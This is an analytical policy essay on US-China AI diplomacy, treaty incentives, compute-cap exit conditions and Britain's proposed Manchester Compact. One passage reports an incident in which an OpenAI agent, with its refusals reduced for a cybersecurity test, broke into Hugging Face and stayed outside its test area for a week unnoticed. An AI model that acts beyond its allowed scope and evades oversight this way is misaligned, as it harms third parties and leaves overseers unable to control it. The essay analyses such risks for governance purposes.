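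It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) guessed that the White House meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported that Bessent planned to raise the subject there. But United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that both governments had confirmed a separate dialogue for 27 November. As of 5 December, neither government seems to have announced that this dialogue took place or published any result. They may have postponed it, or met and said nothing, so the silence is weak evidence that the talks failed. Trump and Xi both plan to attend the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to put something in writing.

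In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would move the talks from reporting accidents to preventing them. It would also be the first item likely to cost companies money or slow them down, and Trump has opposed most rules that do so.

### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"

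On 25 September the White House announced that China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Trump had introduced it at the UN three days earlier, and he has said that all American documents will use it. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake.

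The Chinese government did not use the US wording. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the State Council's text both use "AI" throughout. Mint reported that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". The ministry added that all parties could discuss the question and "seek consensus", which implies that it did not think they had reached one.

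The White House has recently adopted some of Beijing's wording about the relationship. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published in May, described a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the White House was writing "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", as Chinese officials do. For Beijing, this stability also includes keeping competition within "proper limits", as CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains. Trump's officials probably have not accepted those limits by adding the word "respect". Diplomats have long used such phrases to avoid a quarrel without giving way. In 1972 the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China, and American officials have insisted ever since that they did not endorse it.

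Trump and Bessent plainly use "superintelligence" for AI in general, including systems that armies already have, so for now the name doesn't change which systems the channel covers. That could change if the White House used the word as researchers normally do, for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, which is roughly what Sanders and Casar want to ban. No such system is known to exist, so under that meaning there could be no SI incidents yet, and neither government would need to call about an attack by today's agents.

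The two governments might disagree about which incidents require a call. If the image-recognition program in an American drone failed and the drone crashed on a Chinese island, an American official who didn't want to report it could say that the program was ordinary software, not superintelligence. A Chinese official whose text says "AI" would have expected a call. A shared definition would prevent this dispute. Using the same term in both texts would not be enough, because people also disagree about what counts as AI.

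### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The broadest of these understandings is the least documented in writing. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways.

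Bessent first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this includes a drone's choice of route. He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would allow it to be autonomous for minor ones. Later he said that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would require a person to start the operation but let software choose every target afterwards. Negotiators drafting a clause would have had to choose one of these versions, so Bessent was more likely summarising a conversation than an agreed text.

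VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account also mentions no specific limits on military systems. Xi may well have said more in private. His published words are compatible with everything Bessent said, but also with a Chinese army that lets its drones choose their own targets under an officer's general supervision.

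Bessent had a reason to present the trip as a success, and his department, the Treasury, does not control any weapons. A new order from the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would be much better evidence that the presidents had changed anything. A lawyer could argue that even a person who only monitors the AI, as described in the Pentagon's April doctrine, is "involved". Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

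Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless the rules specify which decisions people must make. An officer can approve recommendations too quickly to exercise much judgment over them.

### How both could keep the same promise

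Suppose Chinese and American ships meet near a disputed reef. That morning a Chinese admiral approved a plan to keep foreign vessels out of the area for six hours, and software now directs 200 drones to carry it out. The American ships have a defensive system that automatically fires on anything it classifies as an attacker. An officer monitoring it has eight seconds to cancel each shot.

An American supply ship turns to avoid a fishing boat. The Chinese software classifies the turn as an attempt to enter the area and sends a drone to ram the ship. The American system shoots down thirty drones, and one of its missiles hits a Chinese patrol boat and kills twelve sailors. The officer sees the warning but does not cancel the shot in time.

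China can say it kept the Shenzhen promise because an admiral approved the operation, and the United States can say it did because an officer supervised every shot. Each can also accuse the other of breaking the promise, since no Chinese officer looked at the supply ship before the drone hit it and no American chose to fire at the patrol boat. If the accusations become awkward, both can answer that the promise never applied, because a patrol and an act of self-defence are not major military actions.

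The incident channel may not help much. American officials might call to ask whether the Chinese software had malfunctioned. Chinese officials could reply that the software did what the admiral ordered, so there was no AI incident and the Americans should use the military line. They might also suspect the Americans of trying to learn how the drones work.

A more precise promise would rule out at least one of these defences. If the presidents had agreed that a person must approve each attack on a vessel with people aboard, both navies would have broken the rule. If a person only had to approve each operation in advance, the admiral would have complied, and the Americans would have had to show who approved theirs.

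## Whether states with different fears can join the same AI treaty

Two governments can join the same AI treaty without fearing the same thing, because a government can accept a limit on AI either to prevent a disaster or to hold back a rival. A government can also share another's fear and still refuse the limit.

### A rule for deciding whether to join

Suppose governments are considering a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model. A government that weighs the costs and benefits joins if

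p × H × r + V > S + L

p is the probability of a catastrophe without the treaty, H is the harm it would do, and r is the share of the risk that the treaty would remove. V is the value of restraining a rival, S is the advantage the government gives up, and L is the loss it expects from other members' cheating. The numbers below are invented, with H set at 100 and r at 0.5.

| Country | Harm prevented | Value of restraining a rival | Advantage given up | Loss from cheating | Decision |
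|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 × 100 × 0.5 = 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Joins (5 > 4) |
| B | 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Joins (6.5 > 4) |
| B, later | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Leaves (2.5 < 4) |
| C | 0.10 × 100 × 0.5 = 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | Refuses (5 < 9) |

Officials in state A think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI escapes human control, which is enough to make them join. Officials in state B trust their engineers and put the chance at 1 per cent, but they join because they badly want to stop their rival from building enormous data centres. If the rival's programme later runs into trouble, B gains less from the rival's restraint and leaves, although its view of the danger hasn't changed. Officials in state C agree with A about the danger, but C leads the world in AI and stays out because it would lose too much under the treaty's cap. Shared fear is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient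 for joining.

Two rivals in a truly zero-sum contest can both join only if at least one of them fears some harm. Whatever one side gains from restraint, the other gives up, so V for each equals S for the other. Adding the two inequalities cancels these terms and shows that the harm the two sides expect to prevent must exceed the losses they expect from cheating. They could escape this condition only if they disagreed about who is ahead and each believed that the cap hurts the other more. American and Chinese officials discussing a pause would be more likely to make the opposite mistake, with each side believing that the pause hurts it more.

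One government's decision also affects the others. If C is the rival that B wants to restrain, B has no reason to join once C refuses. If C also trains most of the largest models, a treaty without it might remove only 30 per cent of the risk. A's gain then falls to 3, less than the 4 it gives up by joining, so A drops out too. Small countries have a different reason to stay out, since they get nearly the same protection if only the others accept the cap.

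Strategic culture could affect almost every term in this calculation. A government near the top of Johnston's zero-sum scale will highly value both restraining its rival and its own advantage, and one that thinks conflict is constant will probably expect more cheating. No minister does this arithmetic, and invented numbers can't predict a real vote, but they can help a negotiator see which belief to try to change. More warnings about the danger would persuade C only if they raised its estimate of the probability above 18 per cent, so it may be easier to reduce what C gives up.

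### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept the same result without agreeing on the reasons. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. They argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about a future catastrophe could support many of the same measures.

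*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability".

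The Non-Proliferation Treaty met a weaker condition than that. The two superpowers had a common interest, but many other members joined for other reasons, such as reassurance about a neighbour or help with civilian nuclear power. An AI treaty, then, might require a common understanding only between the United States and China, and if it were narrow, a shared enemy might be enough. Whatever they think about superintelligence, neither wants terrorists to have a model that can design a virus.

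A treaty can also offer countries benefits for joining. Hatz describes a proposal by O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", in which members regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny key inputs to countries that stay out. The shared benefits would appeal to governments whose main fear is exclusion, such as India's. China would be less willing to accept the denial of inputs, which it would see as the American export controls under another name.

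### Scope, wording and verification

Negotiators can try to win over a reluctant government by narrowing the treaty. Suppose they exempt military models, so that the treaty removes 35 per cent of the risk instead of half, and every member gives up only 2. C now gains 3.5 and loses 3 in total, so it joins, as does A. But if B mainly feared its rival's army, the rival's restraint might now be worth only 2 to it. B would then gain 2.35 in total, less than the 3 it loses, and would leave. Since no single scope suits all three countries, negotiators would have to decide whether they need B or C more.

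Deliberately vague wording avoids this choice for a while, because each government can assume that the text means what it wants. Being vague about reasons is safer than being vague about duties. Governments that disagree about why training runs are dangerous can still obey a numerical cap, and inspectors can check whether they do. If the text bans "irresponsible" training, each member can follow its own interpretation, as the two navies did with the Shenzhen promise.

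Verification matters most to governments that join to restrain a rival. If B expected more cheating and raised its estimated loss from 1 to 4, it would leave, and good inspections could bring it back. Even perfect inspections would not persuade C, which would still give up 8 to gain 5. Inspections also carry risks. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

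Third parties such as Singapore might reduce that risk. Tran compares certifying AI systems with regulating medicines. Regulators approve drugs they don't fully understand by requiring trials, phased approval and monitoring after sale. Similar procedures might work for AI, but getting access to the systems would be harder. A drug regulator can refuse to let a company sell its product, whereas Singapore could not make OpenAI or DeepSeek hand over an unreleased model unless their governments agreed.

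### Entry thresholds and reservations

A treaty can include an entry threshold, which delays its obligations until certain states have ratified it. This would solve A's problem, since A could sign and have no obligations until C joined, but it would also give C a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named states to ratify and is still not in force after thirty years. A threshold based on a share of the world's AI computing power would be more flexible, but at present a high threshold could not be met without the United States.

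Reservations let a state join a treaty while refusing a clause. They are useful when the clause is minor, but if C reserves the right to train military models, B gets the same bad deal as under the narrower treaty. International law forbids reservations that defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but members who joined for different reasons may disagree about that purpose, and so about which reservations are allowed.

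### Finke's plan for ending the limits

Members also need to know when the limits will end. In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, and asks what would justify raising the cap. Finke examined earlier agreements on arms and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

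Finke thinks a condition for raising the cap should track the real danger, be easy to verify, respect sovereignty and have worked before. No proposed condition does well on all four criteria. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best but is hard to measure. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the time preparing to restart. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

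The paper therefore recommends a five-year treaty. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to the members' approval. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. Finke reasons that members would need to respond quickly if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two.

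A short notice period makes it easier for the leading country to join, because it can leave quickly. It also makes the treaty less valuable to a country that joins to restrain the leader. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Washington gave notice, the restraint that Beijing had made concessions to get would end in only four months.

The weakest assumption is that the members would rate the danger from AI about as highly as governments rated nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke's first reason for it is that leading figures in AI from the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the two dangers. The second is that governments willing to negotiate limits would probably share this view. But most of the signatories were scientists and executives, who don't decide whether their countries sign treaties. Trump has called the fear that AI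 will destroy humanity a hoax. The second reason overlooks governments like B's, which would negotiate eagerly to restrain a rival even though they think the danger is small. Fear of nuclear war also didn't always lead to agreement in the 1960s. China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

Finke ranks accuracy above sovereignty and ease of verification, and says that these last two matter less when members believe strongly in the danger. If some members don't, a treaty that ends on a fixed date looks better than one whose end depends on a judgement about safety research. A fixed date also means that members don't have to agree on why they limited AI, which Finke notes they must do before they can tell whether the risks have fallen. Suppose experts announce after five years that they can keep advanced AI under control. State A, which feared losing control of AI,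 would want to raise the cap. State B, which feared a rival, would want to keep it because the rival would be as threatening as ever.

The five-year deadline also gives an advantage to the members that care least about the danger. Because the treaty ends unless the members reach an agreement, a government that wants the cap gone only has to reject every proposal. A frightened government might accept weak conditions to keep any limits at all. Finke suggests that the consent of some members could be enough, which would weaken the threat of a veto but might discourage governments from joining.

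### Whether a serious incident would align fears

Finke expects beliefs about AI to converge as the risks become clearer. Hatz's review cites some historical support from Zaidi and Dafoe. They found that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led great powers to discuss proposals that would normally have seemed naive. But the Baruch Plan failed, and the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb.

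An AI accident can have the same double effect. When software agents break into a company, officials learn that the agents are dangerous, and also that they could break into an enemy's computers. If C raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 15 per cent, it would gain 7.5 from the treaty and still refuse to join. If it also decided that advanced AI was worth more as a weapon, and raised the value of its advantage from 8 to 11, it would not join until its estimate exceeded 24 per cent. In Jungherr's survey of public opinion, people who saw more risk in AI also supported its military use slightly more.

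The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is better evidence for convergence. Radiation crossed many borders, the cause soon became clear, and no rival could be blamed. Within five months governments had drafted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union and the United States both signed. It required them to warn one another but did not limit their reactors. An AI accident with the same features might well produce an agreement on warnings, but the leading countries would give up much more by accepting a limit on training.

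### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a good test case because OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI made the admission a few days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), the agent was outside its test area for a week before the company noticed.

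Several American analysts drew conclusions that favored regulation. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, wanted enforceable standards instead of voluntary ones, and Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, found deep flaws in the companies' security and the government's oversight. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, describes the lawsuits and investigations that followed as a whirlwind.

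The White House did not change its view of international rules. On 1 September, about six weeks after the disclosure, it said it would ask the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to create new institutions for governing AI. That week, the head of the Financial Stability Board, an international body, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Later that month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

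Between May and September, however, Bessent added uncontrolled agents to the dangers he wanted to discuss with China, and the two countries agreed on the incident channel. The break-in probably contributed, although no official has said so. Like the convention after Chernobyl, the channel is for warnings and doesn't restrict what either country builds.

There is less sign of change elsewhere. Chinese regulators were already warning about loss of control before the break-in. Michael Parekh, an American commentator, wrote at the end of September that governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". The Trump administration also drew attention to a different danger when it cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model, which reminded AI thinkers outside the United States how much their countries depended on American companies. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe reported that these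 thinkers panicked and urged their governments to act.

Britain's position changed most. Just before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, Manthorpe found that AI was not a priority for him. *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian report from klaipeda.diena.lt, says Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global principles and standards. After a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in late November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attackers had used AI tools and that the world was at a tipping point.

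The order of events suggests that the November attack increased Burnham's urgency but did not change his direction. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, quotes one source as saying that the attack made him take the matter seriously. Other allies credited a steady build-up of reports and persuasion by people such as the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. The former technology secretary Liz Kendall said that before Burnham arrived, the government had already discussed focusing on AI for the G20. Nobody has established who carried out the attack, and a minister who suspected a hostile state could as easily have asked for better weapons as for a treaty.

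### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 10 Downing Street, sets out four guardrails.

| Guardrail | Fear it addresses | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in | Loss of control, especially if AI builds its own successors | Few to the words, since governments define control differently |
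| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Accidents and attacks that companies keep quiet | Reports could reveal secrets or weaknesses to a rival |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Careless companies | Washington opposes new oversight bodies; Beijing may distrust foreign testers |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Misuse, and to some extent unequal access | Governments disagree about who the bad actors are, and about open models |

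The compact's four guardrails address A's fears well. Britain resembles A because it takes the danger seriously and has few companies that would have to slow down. The compact offers much less to a government like B's, which mainly wants to restrain a rival, because none of the guardrails mentions armies or the balance of power between countries.

The United States is closest to C, except that its president publicly rates the danger far lower. Burnham would have to convince Trump that the compact costs American companies very little, or that it would slow China more. Britain's AI Security Institute gives it one advantage in making this argument. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). American officials might value its test results even if they dislike its recommendations.

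China shares some of the fear and would like to restrain the United States, but it has reasons to distrust Britain as host. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. In the same month, Burnham announced a partnership with Washington to defend critical infrastructure with AI. Chinese officials may doubt that such a close American ally would keep the details of Chinese models to itself. They would also prefer to write rules at the UN or in the organisation Xi has proposed.

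Developing countries in the G20 have other priorities. At the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which the United States did not attend, South Africa, Brazil and India treated access to AI as a condition of development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The compact comes closest to addressing their concerns in its fourth guardrail, which promises AI for science and medicine. Offering them testing tools, training or computing power would probably persuade them more than another warning about self-improving machines.

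The G20's record shows that rival states are quite likely to agree on joint statements about AI. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, which found no language of rivalry in passages on AI governance. Turobov takes this as evidence that the group has protected cooperation on AI from other disputes. A simpler explanation is that the texts were non-binding and required no member to give up an advantage, so rivals had no reason to quarrel over them.

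British officials seem to expect the United States, China or both to oppose a formal agreement on AI regulation. Enikos describes a two-stage plan in which that agreement would come only after technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. Some officials speak of a "coalition of the willing", and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing interest in cooperation among middle powers. Such a coalition could agree on stricter rules than the whole G20 could, but it would leave out the countries that train most of the advanced models. It could influence those countries' companies only if its members were prepared to keep untested models out of their markets.

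Timing is another difficulty. Burnham has said the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). But British officials expect no separate session on AI in Miami this month, and Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expects detailed talks only in 2027.

Incident reporting is the part most likely to attract both the United States and China, since they have already accepted a channel for it and would give up little by issuing a warning. The compact could also define an incident, which their own texts do not. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on. Trump would have to accept the kind of oversight he has told the G20 not to create, and Xi would have to let British scientists, or someone he trusted more, examine Chinese models before their release.
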